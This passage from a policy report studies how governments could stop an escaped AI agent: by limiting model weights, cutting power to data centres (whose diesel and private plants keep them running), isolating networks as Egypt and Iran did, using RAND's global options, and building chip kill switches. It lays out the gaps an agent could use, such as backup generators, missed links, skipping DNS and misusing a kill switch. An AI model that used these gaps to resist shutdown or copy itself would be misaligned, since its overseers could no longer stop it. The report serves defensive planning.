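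Cloud providers matter more for large models because they rent out the chips that most users lack. They can stop any copy they serve themselves, such as Amazon's copies of Ergo. They can also close a customer's account if they know the customer is running a banned model. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks on cloud customers, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent computers under a false name. These checks would not affect people who use their own hardware.

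Governments could inspect large privately owned clusters. Barnett and colleagues rate such inspections as technically ready, but limits on personal computers as far from ready. Controls built into chips could eventually cover more computers. For now, inspections work best for models that are too large to run outside these clusters.

A legal ban on use, such as the registry scheme proposed in 2023, could remove a model from most commercial products over weeks or months, even where authorities cannot reach the hardware. It would have no practical effect on an agent running without anyone's permission.

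Stolen weights are harder to deal with than published ones in one respect, because a thief need not put them on a hosting site where others would notice. The developer may not know about the theft. But fewer people hold copies, so investigators who act early might find them all. Early action might also find every copy of an agent that copies itself to other machines. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case, in which the agent has spread to a few data centers that are easy to locate, and a pessimistic one, in which many copies run on personal computers. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down the agent in the pessimistic case, and the approaches they suggest researching include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

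### The decision before release

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not publishing the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on July 16 and released the weights on July 27, so for 11 days it could still have withdrawn the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published during those 11 days, found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. But neither the UK nor the US government had authority over a company in Beijing. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, 2026).

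Barnett and colleagues think most plans for a halt need limits on open release, and warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures. Their plan for a late response would exempt personal computers, unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread. Early limits on a few developers could therefore spare everyone else some intrusive controls later.

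The case for openness also rests partly on this permanence. AISI says the benefits include keeping data private and relying on a model that its provider cannot change or discontinue. A hospital with a downloaded model would have a fallback if a commercial provider shut down its service. Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls his claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

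Most of these benefits don't require a model with the most dangerous abilities, so a limit that applied only above a tested level of risk would preserve many of them. Regulators would sometimes misjudge that level. If they were too strict, the developer could publish the weights later, but if they were too lenient, nobody could recall the weights.

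## Cutting the electricity to data centers

Cutting the electricity to a data center could stop a copy of an AI model that its developer can't control because it is running on somebody else's server. Utilities know which large data centers they supply and how to disconnect a customer, so the measure would probably work in an emergency whatever software was running. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States government decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system this way, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally.

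### A case that favours a power cut

The argument uses the fictional cyber firm described earlier, whose agent runs on rented servers and adapts faster than its victims' defenders can respond. A power cut is about as likely to work here as it would ever be, because the agent is running in an identifiable place and nobody can stop it through software.

Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

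The firm's address is not enough to locate the agent. A utility knows how much electricity a building uses but not which programs run inside it. Investigators would have to trace the agent to particular servers with help from the firm, whose logs are false, or from the data center's operator. By then the agent might have rented servers elsewhere, since it can create credentials under the firm's billing account. Each extra site could involve another utility and another set of officials.

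If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A judge could presumably order the data center's operator to switch off one tenant's servers and leave the others running, but getting the order would take time. They call their paper a diagnosis and propose no remedy. They criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

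### When Northern Virginia's data centers left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and several accidents there have shown what happens when the grid supply falters. On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, which short-circuited six times in 82 seconds as automatic equipment tried to restore it. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, many data centers had controls that counted the dips in voltage. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid.) Bauer (2025) calls this design "3 strikes you're out" in a NERC slide presentation, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. After three dips within a minute, the controls switched the building to its own power supply and kept it there until staff reconnected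 it by hand.

About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at once, which its operators had not anticipated. On February 17, 2025, about 1,500 more megawatts dropped off in the same area, according to PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago.

On July 22, 2026, the loss was more than twice as large. According to Dominion Energy, the local utility, a transmission line went down early that morning, and the data centers' internal controls disconnected them from the grid and started their backup power (Shafaqna, *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers*, 2026). Nieboer's *Load at Play* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 megawatts shifted "within seconds" and that the demand returned once conditions were normal. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 3,800 megawatts. It was the largest such loss PJM had experienced, and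 it followed a fault that the grid's protective equipment had cleared correctly.

In these events the computers kept running, because a data center's batteries carry the load for the short time its generators need to start. An order to cut grid power would presumably trigger the same automatic switch. Data centers can also stay on backup power for several days, as some did after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* summarises this account from the state's environmental regulator.

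404 Media reported that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago during the July 2026 event. A grid's generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large block of demand vanishes, generators produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either climbs too far, equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and the disturbance can spread.

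PJM's control center quickly cut generation to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz, according to the American Public Power Association. It also adjusted other equipment to bring the voltage down. PJM was back within its control limit, a measure of the balance between supply and demand, in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. The 2024 loss was milder, but NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that NERC took it seriously because planners had designed the grid to survive the sudden loss of a large power plant and had not planned for so much demand disappearing at once.

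A deliberate national shutdown could be larger than any of these accidents. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* reports on a Harvard study of 403 of the biggest American data centers, which used 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, an average of about 9,400 megawatts. The July 2026 loss, in one part of one state, was about 40% of that average. The country's several separate grids would share the effect of a national cut, but the number of such sites has more than doubled since April 2025.

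Officials can manage the hazard if they plan for it. PJM's operators handled a surprise in nine minutes, so with warning they could reduce generation as the data centers are disconnected. Disconnecting them in stages is slower, though, and in the Brown scenario the agent is already inside utilities' systems, where it might see the preparations.

Regulators have so far treated these losses as a reliability problem. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers that "they should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault like July's. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that policy has dealt with what data centers cost other customers and must also deal with how they behave. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) commits NERC to acting now on the risks from large computing sites. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*,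 expects mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would require sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. These rules would make accidental losses rarer but leave the backup generators in place.

### How long the diesel lasts

Most backup generators burn diesel from tanks on the site. A gallon of diesel holds about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that, around 14 kilowatt-hours, into electricity. A data center that draws 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, therefore burns roughly 7,000 gallons an hour on backup power. The table shows how long different stocks of fuel would last at full load and with three quarters of the building switched off.

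| Diesel on site | Running time at 100 megawatts | Running time at 25 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 gallons | 1 day | 4 days |
| 340,000 gallons | 2 days | 8 days |
| 510,000 gallons | 3 days | 12 days |

The right-hand column matters because an agent doesn't need the whole building. If the operator, or an agent controlling the building's systems, shed the other load, the fuel could last more than a week, provided staff could share it among the generators still running. Road tankers carry about 9,000 gallons each, so 19 deliveries a day would keep the full site running indefinitely. Police could turn the tankers away at the gate, but cutting the power would then require a blockade lasting days.

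A data center with two days of diesel could have kept OpenAI's agents running without grid power for most of their attack on Hugging Face.

This makes cutting the grid supply less useful than its place at the top of the Brown ladder suggests. Officials would need it only when the data center's operator won't or can't switch off the servers, and the same operator controls the backup power, so somebody would also have to enter the building and stop the generators. A grid cut by itself would work quickly only at a site with little or no backup, although it would limit how long an operator who was holding out could keep the servers running.

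### Emergency powers written for shortages

In the United States, states are responsible for making sure there are enough power plants, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The Department of Energy's one direct power over generation comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which is the obvious place to look for authority to act in an AI emergency.

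Section 202(c) is fast enough. In a war or an emergency, the department can order companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity on its own initiative, with no notice or hearing. The law protects a company that obeys, even if a court later sets the order aside. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it. According to the National Law Review, the department issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, for crises such as heatwaves and hurricanes, and has issued 61 in the last two years.

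Congress wrote the power to keep electricity flowing, and the actions it covers (generating, delivering, exchanging and transmitting) are all ways of supplying it. A government lawyer could argue that control over delivery includes the power to stop delivering to one customer, and the statute does allow for emergencies with "other causes" than a shortage. But that would be a new use of the section.

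In 2026 the department's use of its powers came closer to disconnecting data centers. On June 29, during a heatwave, PJM requested and received authority to call on standby generators for the third time that year. It had just written a formal procedure for such requests, according to *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026), a blog post on that week's grid operations. In October another emergency order authorized directing "large-load customers" to backup power if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026).

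These orders can take a data center off the public grid at short notice, but they are meant to free electricity for other customers while the data center keeps running on its own generators. Those generators would also keep the computers running if grid power were cut to stop them.

A federal appeals court has since made it harder to use section 202(c) broadly. In May 2025, a week before the Michigan utility Consumers Energy was due to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant, the department ordered it to keep the plant available. State and federal regulators had already agreed that the region didn't need the plant. Michigan sued, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit overturned the order. The judges described the power as a narrow, last-resort backstop and defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". Before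 acting, the department must find that the state responsible has not taken the necessary steps and will not take them in time.

Under that definition, an AI agent in a well-supplied data center is not an emergency, however much damage it does to hospitals or banks, because it poses no risk to the grid. In the Brown scenario, the agent has broken into utilities, so the department could argue that it threatened the electricity supply and that the state could not respond in time. The department would need evidence for this. The court rejected its case for the Campbell order partly because it relied on the mere possibility of a shortfall, without specifying when or where one might happen or how likely it was.

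However, the Campbell order worked. The utility rehired staff, bought coal at inflated prices and lost more than $100 million within months, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). The order had expired by the time the court overturned it. A government that cut off a data center on a doubtful reading of the law might likewise keep it disconnected for weeks before a judge ruled, and the utility might comply because the statute would protect it. Colgan and colleagues limit their claim to what officials could do within the law.

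However, a doubtful order is a poor basis for planning, because a utility's lawyers may hesitate over an unprecedented one when minutes matter. Klass and Owen also object to the wider trend of presidents using powers meant for wartime and sudden crises to make decisions that Congress gave to expert regulators. An AI shutdown ordered this way would add to that trend.

### Cutting data centers first in a shortage

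Grid operators have their own reason to want authority over data centers, because demand for electricity is growing faster than supply. In August 2026 PJM proposed an emergency procedure for shortages, under which it would tell utilities to reduce or transfer the demand of data centers and other large users before anyone cut off households. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that the procedure would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more from June 2027. PJM had said that it lacked the authority to curtail power to those sites and would need state governments' cooperation, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. The ZURB article describes the plan as though PJM could carry it out alone.

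Federal regulators had rejected the plan by mid-October, according to Kyrylenko (2026), *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*. The country's largest grid operator therefore could not count on cutting power to data centers first even during an electricity shortage, the emergency that grid law exists to handle. It could count on this even less in an emergency caused by software.

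In June 2025 Texas passed a law setting out when the grid operator can disconnect large users such as data centers and chip factories, according to the Engineering Ethics Blog, which summarises an Associated Press report. The state's grid is largely independent of the rest of the country's. Memories of a winter blackout that killed dozens of people helped the law pass. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* reports interest in the idea within PJM and in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the Great Plains. Even before the Texas law, some large customers had agreed to let their utilities disconnect them in emergencies.

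The Texas law also allows disconnection only during a shortage, so nobody can use it to cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing. It may still help, because a utility that might have to disconnect data centers in a shortage needs to know which switches feed them, whom to call and how fast it can reduce their demand without destabilizing the grid. Officials would need the same knowledge in an AI emergency. Legislators could extend the law to AI emergencies, much as the bills in Congress would let officials order a developer to stop. They would also have to require data centers to turn off their on-site generators, which a law written for shortages has no reason to do.

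### Data centers with their own power plants

Diesel generators delay the effect of a power cut by days. A data center with its own power plant might not be affected by one at all. Several developers are building such plants because the public grid can't connect their data centers quickly enough.

*Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah where Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses. In Texas, an investment trust backed by the former energy secretary Rick Perry plans a complex with four new nuclear reactors and three gas plants. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The article also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58% of data centers' power would have to come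 from alternative sources if they kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid. The estimate isn't a forecast, since expansion could slow down instead, but it shows how strong the incentive is to find power outside the grid.

Equipment shortages will hold back some of these projects. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid and temporary on-site plants need many of the same scarce components as ordinary grid projects, so building privately avoids some permits and connection queues but not the wait for parts. Utilities also build some of the plants for data centers. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants to supply a Meta data center, and it could in principle cut that supply.

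Private power plants seem to be making a grid cut less effective, especially at the largest new AI sites, where it would otherwise matter most. Older sites and rented space of the kind in the Brown scenario still depend on the public grid, with diesel generators as backup. Gas turbines at private plants burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, so a pipeline company could stop most of them by closing a valve, much sooner than a blockade could exhaust a diesel tank. Officials would need authority over the gas supply and would have to check that the site had no diesel in reserve. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, so only its operator or the officials who license it could realistically stop it.

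Congress has yet to decide how to regulate data centers that generate their own electricity but stay connected to the grid, according to MacCarthy and Klaus in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*. Their concern is who pays for the grid, but the rules will also affect a shutdown, because conditions attached to a grid connection could include an obligation to stop on-site generation when ordered. A site with no grid connection would escape such conditions, though it could be shut down without disturbing anyone else's electricity supply.

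### Other tenants in the building

Cutting power to a data center affects every program running there, not only a dangerous agent. Gianluca Guidi, who led the Harvard study, told CBS News that every email, posted photo, streamed show and question to an AI chatbot passes through a data center. Loudoun County's data centers serve the federal government, the military and their contractors, according to kilovar1959.

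The agent and the other services in the building keep running until officials stop the generators, and then everything goes off together. The data center's operator could instead disconnect a single customer's racks, the cabinets that hold its servers. This is the main reason to prefer a court order against the operator despite the delay. Without the operator's help, officials would have to find out who else had servers in the building before cutting the power, and some of those tenants might be government agencies working on the same emergency.

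## Cutting network connections, from national shutdowns to the global internet

A data center running on its own generators still needs a network connection to affect anyone outside the building. Cutting that connection would leave the computers on, but an AI agent inside could no longer break into other organisations or copy itself to machines elsewhere. If the building is known, its operator and the firms that own its fibre lines could cut its connection. If nobody knows which buildings to disconnect, officials might consider cutting off a region, a country or the whole internet. Governments have often disconnected whole countries, usually to control people rather than to stop software, and those shutdowns are the best evidence of how the method works and what harm it does.

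### How Egypt disconnected

The internet is a collection of separately run networks. Each one uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, use these announcements to decide where to send it. If a provider withdraws its announcements, traffic from other networks stops arriving, even though the provider's cables and computers still work.

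On January 27, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. About 2,500 of the 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses visible from abroad disappeared within 20 minutes, according to a technical study summarized by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship.

Egypt's shutdown required few companies to act. The country's networks reached the outside world through 52 providers, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Watching Egypt disappear from the Internet*, and four of these were much larger than the rest. Cowie (2011) reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* that every bank, school, embassy and government office that relied on those four was cut off from the rest of the world. The legal authority to order the shutdown was also already in place. Datamation quotes a statement from Vodafone,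 one of the four, that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue such an order and obliged the company to comply.

The next day, 239 Egyptian networks were still reachable, and the provider Noor seemed unaffected, according to CircleID (2011). The fibre-optic cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also kept working, because the providers had withdrawn routes without disabling the cables. Withdrawing routes also made the shutdown easy to reverse. It lasted more than five days, but when the routes began to return on February 2, more than 2,500 were back within 27 minutes.

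### How Iran stayed offline for 88 days

Iran has prepared for shutdowns by building the National Information Network, a domestic system that carries state-approved sites and services. The government can cut links to the outside world and leave this network running. It did so for about 20 days in January 2026, during nationwide protests, and again for 88 days from February 28, after American and Israeli strikes. The monitoring group NetBlocks called the second shutdown the longest nationwide blackout on record and measured connectivity at about 1% of its pre-war level, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country*.

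Iran's government can cut ordinary connections with one order to the providers, according to Philenews' *Ιράν*, a Greek-language report. Blocking satellite links takes continuous effort. In January the authorities jammed the satellite internet service Starlink, and users initially lost about 30% of their data packets, rising to 80% in some areas. According to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink*, the authorities can also send false GPS signals to hinder the activation of new terminals, and they seize terminals through patrols, drone searches and raids on sellers. Possessing a terminal can bring a prison sentence of six months to two years, but people kept smuggling them in.

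Some Iranians kept access to the global internet. The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) describes a small number of approved SIM cards that still worked for a few permitted sites, and a service called "Internet Pro" that helped raise traffic slightly in late April. This was more selective than Egypt's shutdown, and it implies that Iran's providers could let some connections through while blocking the rest. Doing so takes equipment and preparation that a government improvising in an emergency may not have.

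Even a nearly complete cut can leave enough capacity for some purposes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that a measure of Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level at the start of Iran's shutdown to more than 75% by the end, while internet traffic stayed below 1%. We can't tell from the data who made the transactions or whether households could reach their wallets, so this is weak evidence. But payments need very little bandwidth, and an AI agent renting computers with cryptocurrency would need little more.

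Iran took longer than Egypt to restore internet access. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered its return on May 26, but hardliners and the Revolutionary Guards opposed him, and an administrative court halted the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that connectivity (whether devices can connect) soon reached about 86% of its earlier level, but traffic (how much data people move) was at only about 40%.

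### What the shutdown cost

According to VOA, the Iranian government acknowledged direct losses of tens of millions of dollars a day and said that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, puts the losses at more than $6 million a day. Neither report includes a method, so the two numbers may count different things.

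An 88-day shutdown would cost about $530 million at $6 million a day, and about $1.8 billion at $20 million a day, the least that "tens of millions" can mean. The $6 million figure is less than seven cents a day for each of Iran's 90 million people, which suggests that it covers only a narrow part of the economy, such as online sales. Counting only direct losses also leaves out later ones, such as those from businesses that stay closed or customers who have found other suppliers. The war was damaging the economy at the same time, so the effect of the shutdown would be hard to isolate even in a careful study.

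Other harms are easier to observe. Residents of Tehran at times paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, about 100 times the price before the protests. Freelancers and people with online careers lost their incomes. The authorities also cut phone lines for part of the period, so families could not reach relatives abroad. In a war zone, a shutdown also makes it harder for aid workers to deliver supplies and for civilians to find safe routes out, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025).

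Iran's experience shows that a country of 90 million can get through three months without normal access to the global internet, but Iran had a domestic network to fall back on. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on cloud services hosted abroad would lose much more from the same cut, and the losses would come on the first day.

### What keeps running inside

Disconnecting a country from the internet leaves the computers inside it running. A model can run offline, so an agent could continue any task that used only local files and machines.

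Egypt's shutdown provides a small piece of evidence about software that nobody inside the country was controlling. Some Egyptian computers were already infected with Conficker, a worm that scans the internet for other machines to infect. According to Lantern, some of them kept sending this scanning traffic abroad after their routes had disappeared, because providers had withdrawn the routes but had not filtered outgoing data. Replies could not get back, so the worm could no longer hold a two-way exchange with a computer abroad. To stop the outgoing traffic too, providers would have had to filter it.

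An agent inside the isolated area could also keep attacking other systems there. If the agent in the Brown University scenario had broken into American utilities and hospitals from a data center in Virginia, isolating the United States would leave it connected to all of them. A shutdown like Iran's, which keeps a domestic network running so that daily life can continue, would preserve the agent's access too.

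National isolation works better when the agent and its model are on opposite sides of the cut, because the agent can do very little without the model's answers. Isolation could also stop an agent from copying itself abroad. In both cases, the delay helps only if people inside the country can find the machines and switch them off in that time.

### Many providers and many cables

Egypt's government needed 52 providers to obey, and at least one apparently kept operating. The more providers a country has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to carry out an order. If each provider independently had a 99% chance of disconnecting on time, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 96% with four providers, about 59% with 52, and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Real failures would not be independent, since a confusing order would confuse many companies at once, but the calculation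 shows why a government that can cut off nearly everyone may still miss someone.

A single missed connection could matter a great deal when the goal is to contain an AI system, because even a home connection could carry a large model out of the country in about a day. A few missed connections hardly matter for censorship, since most people still can't get online. Agents need far less capacity to coordinate than to move a model, and a link of 100 kilobits per second could carry about 12 messages of 1,000 characters each second.

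The physical network adds more routes to close. Traffic leaves a large, wealthy country through undersea cables, land lines and satellites, and large technology companies run private links that bypass the public exchange points where networks meet. An American shutdown would therefore involve many companies that differ in their equipment, lawyers and willingness to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues saw the same difficulty at a single data center.

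### Three options against an AI spread worldwide

Copies of a model can spread to computers that nobody has listed, and isolating any single country would then not contain them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Other experts quoted in the article doubt that the summer's incidents pointed to such a takeover. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, blamed the incidents on "extremely lax" security around agents that did what their training rewarded.

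RAND researchers have studied the extreme case. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) made it the subject of a crisis exercise in *Infinite Potential*, and Vermeer (2025) examined the technical options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes that an AI system is spreading around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. Three met these conditions well enough to examine, and he found none of them reliable.

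#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. The aim of using one against an AI would be to damage the computers it runs on.

Vermeer doubts that it would. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces its strength about tenfold. Large data centers may be among the better protected buildings. He thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only a fairly small area, so he estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

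The electrical grid is more exposed than the computers, because long wires pick up more of the pulse. The attack might therefore mainly cause a huge power cut. Sites with working generators could keep running for days, but homes and hospitals without them could not. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting power to specific targets would probably be better where officials can identify them.

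#### A global internet shutdown

The internet has no central off switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to approximate one. The first resembles Egypt's shutdown on a world scale. A small group of companies, the Tier 1 providers, run the backbone that connects other networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States. Vermeer expects that monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

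The second targets the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. However, it would be slow. Many other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would not start failing for about a day, which would give the AI time to make many more copies of itself.

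An AI that had saved the numerical addresses it needed would not have to use domain names. Vermeer regards the assumption that it would need them as the weakest one behind the plan. His objection is strongest for the very capable system he has in mind. A less capable agent that relied on ordinary software would probably have more trouble without domain names, though it would also be less likely to justify such a drastic step.

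The third way is to disconnect the hardware. Networks connect at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Traffic is concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. A complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still travel over private lines and satellites.

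Any of these plans would cause severe damage. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that depend on the internet. A plan that worked would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

#### AI against AI

Vermeer's last option is to send specialised AI tools after the rogue system. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that spread to the computers running the rogue system and use up their processing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

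Vermeer thinks this option is relatively more likely to work than the other two, and it would do less damage to infrastructure. A hunter/killer would have a large advantage because its makers could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But to win, the hunter/killer might need so much independence that people lost control of it too, and limits that kept it obedient might make it too weak. The vermin's designers would want a built-in kill switch to clear them away afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

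#### What Vermeer leaves out

Vermeer excludes from his analysis cutting power to particular data centers, separating parts of a network, and anything that would require long negotiation with other countries. His pessimism therefore applies to one government acting alone and without warning against an AI that is already everywhere, and has little bearing on an agent in a few known buildings. He argues that if governments agreed on plans before a crisis, they could make many quick local and national responses instead of one global one. He also concludes that the lack of a reliable remedy makes prevention more important.

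### How governments have used the power

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers documented 564 internet shutdowns worldwide, or about one every two days. The yearly totals were 196, 213 and 155, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022). Governments ordered most of them around mass demonstrations, elections, military operations and coups, and communal violence. The same source describes governments using shutdowns to quell protests, avoid losing elections and support military takeovers.

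Officials can change their stated reasons for using the same shutdown power. In January 2026 Iran's government said it was countering disinformation, while critics said it wanted to keep footage of the protests from reaching the outside world. From February it cited the war. Later, when it was deliberately slowing connections, a spokesperson said this protected people and databases from cyberattacks. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, and a claim that a dangerous AI agent was loose on the country's networks would be just as hard to check. A shutdown adds to the difficulty because it cuts off the journalists and citizens who might challenge the government's account.

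Those who order a shutdown often exempt themselves or their allies. Associated Press' *The day part of the Internet died* (2011) noted during Egypt's shutdown that a government can keep its military online while everyone else loses access. According to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*, Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates civil liberties, calls Iran's internet a "two-tier" system in which a limited group keeps unrestricted access. Exemptions reduce the pressure to end a shutdown, since the people who could end it suffer least. Iran's government admitted heavy losses and still kept the country offline for 88 days, so losses alone don't seem to restrain a government much.

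This record is a strong argument against giving any government a standing power to disconnect a whole country in an AI emergency. Shutdowns are very effective against protesters, who need to reach large numbers of people, but much less so against an AI agent that can work inside the country or through one missed link. Supporters could reply that a country might someday need this power to keep copies of an AI system from leaving, and that an independent court could limit its use. But courts do not always limit shutdowns. In Iran, for example, the court intervened to stop the internet from being restored.

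A narrower power would be harder to abuse. An order that named a particular building or customer, described what the system there had done and expired within days would be little help to a government trying to silence a city. Against an agent on known hardware, it would also work better than isolating the country, because it would cut the agent off from both domestic and foreign victims.

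## Chips that stop on command or stop without permission

Cutting off electricity or network connections stops only the machines that officials have found. If a chip needed an authority's permission to compute, the authority could stop it by withholding permission, even in a smuggler's warehouse or at a data center with its own power plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rated off switches built into chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

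### How the two designs work

A kill signal is a command to stop. An official signs the command with a secret key, a network carries it to the chip, and a security circuit on the chip checks the signature and shuts the chip down. Anyone who wants the chip to keep running can unplug the network cable or filter out the command. The official would then get no reply and couldn't tell whether the chip had stopped or been disconnected.

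A chip with a dead-man switch runs only while it holds a current licence, so the authority can stop it by not issuing the next one. OpenAI's Control Room already works roughly like this inside one company, since the inference engines deny every request if Control Room goes down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that withholding a licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any order to stop.

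The idea reached policymakers through *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. It proposed a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls hardware) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared the licence to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It expected the first use to be export control, where a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, with international agreements on AI to come later.

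Petrie, Aarne and colleagues put the check in a separate "guarantee processor" that all of the AI chip's data would pass through. A sealed enclosure would hold the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody could set this off remotely, so an enemy couldn't use it as a weapon. The guarantee processor could also enforce other rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model. It could stop the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months or so, and the rule-makers could shorten that interval in a crisis.

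Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the check across thousands of small circuits inside the chip. Each of these "security blocks" does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and goes through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
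4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Each block stores only a public key, which can check the authority's signature but can't create one, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret to steal. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong. To keep using the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the attacker has to succeed only once. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

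In an emergency, a chip running at a quarter of its speed could stretch a one-week allowance to four weeks, because the allowance counts operations. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. Even a brief power cut that got past the backup supply would therefore cancel any remaining permission, but every chip would also need a new licence after an ordinary blackout.

### How each design fails

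| Problem | Chip with a kill signal | Chip with a dead-man switch |
|---|---|---|
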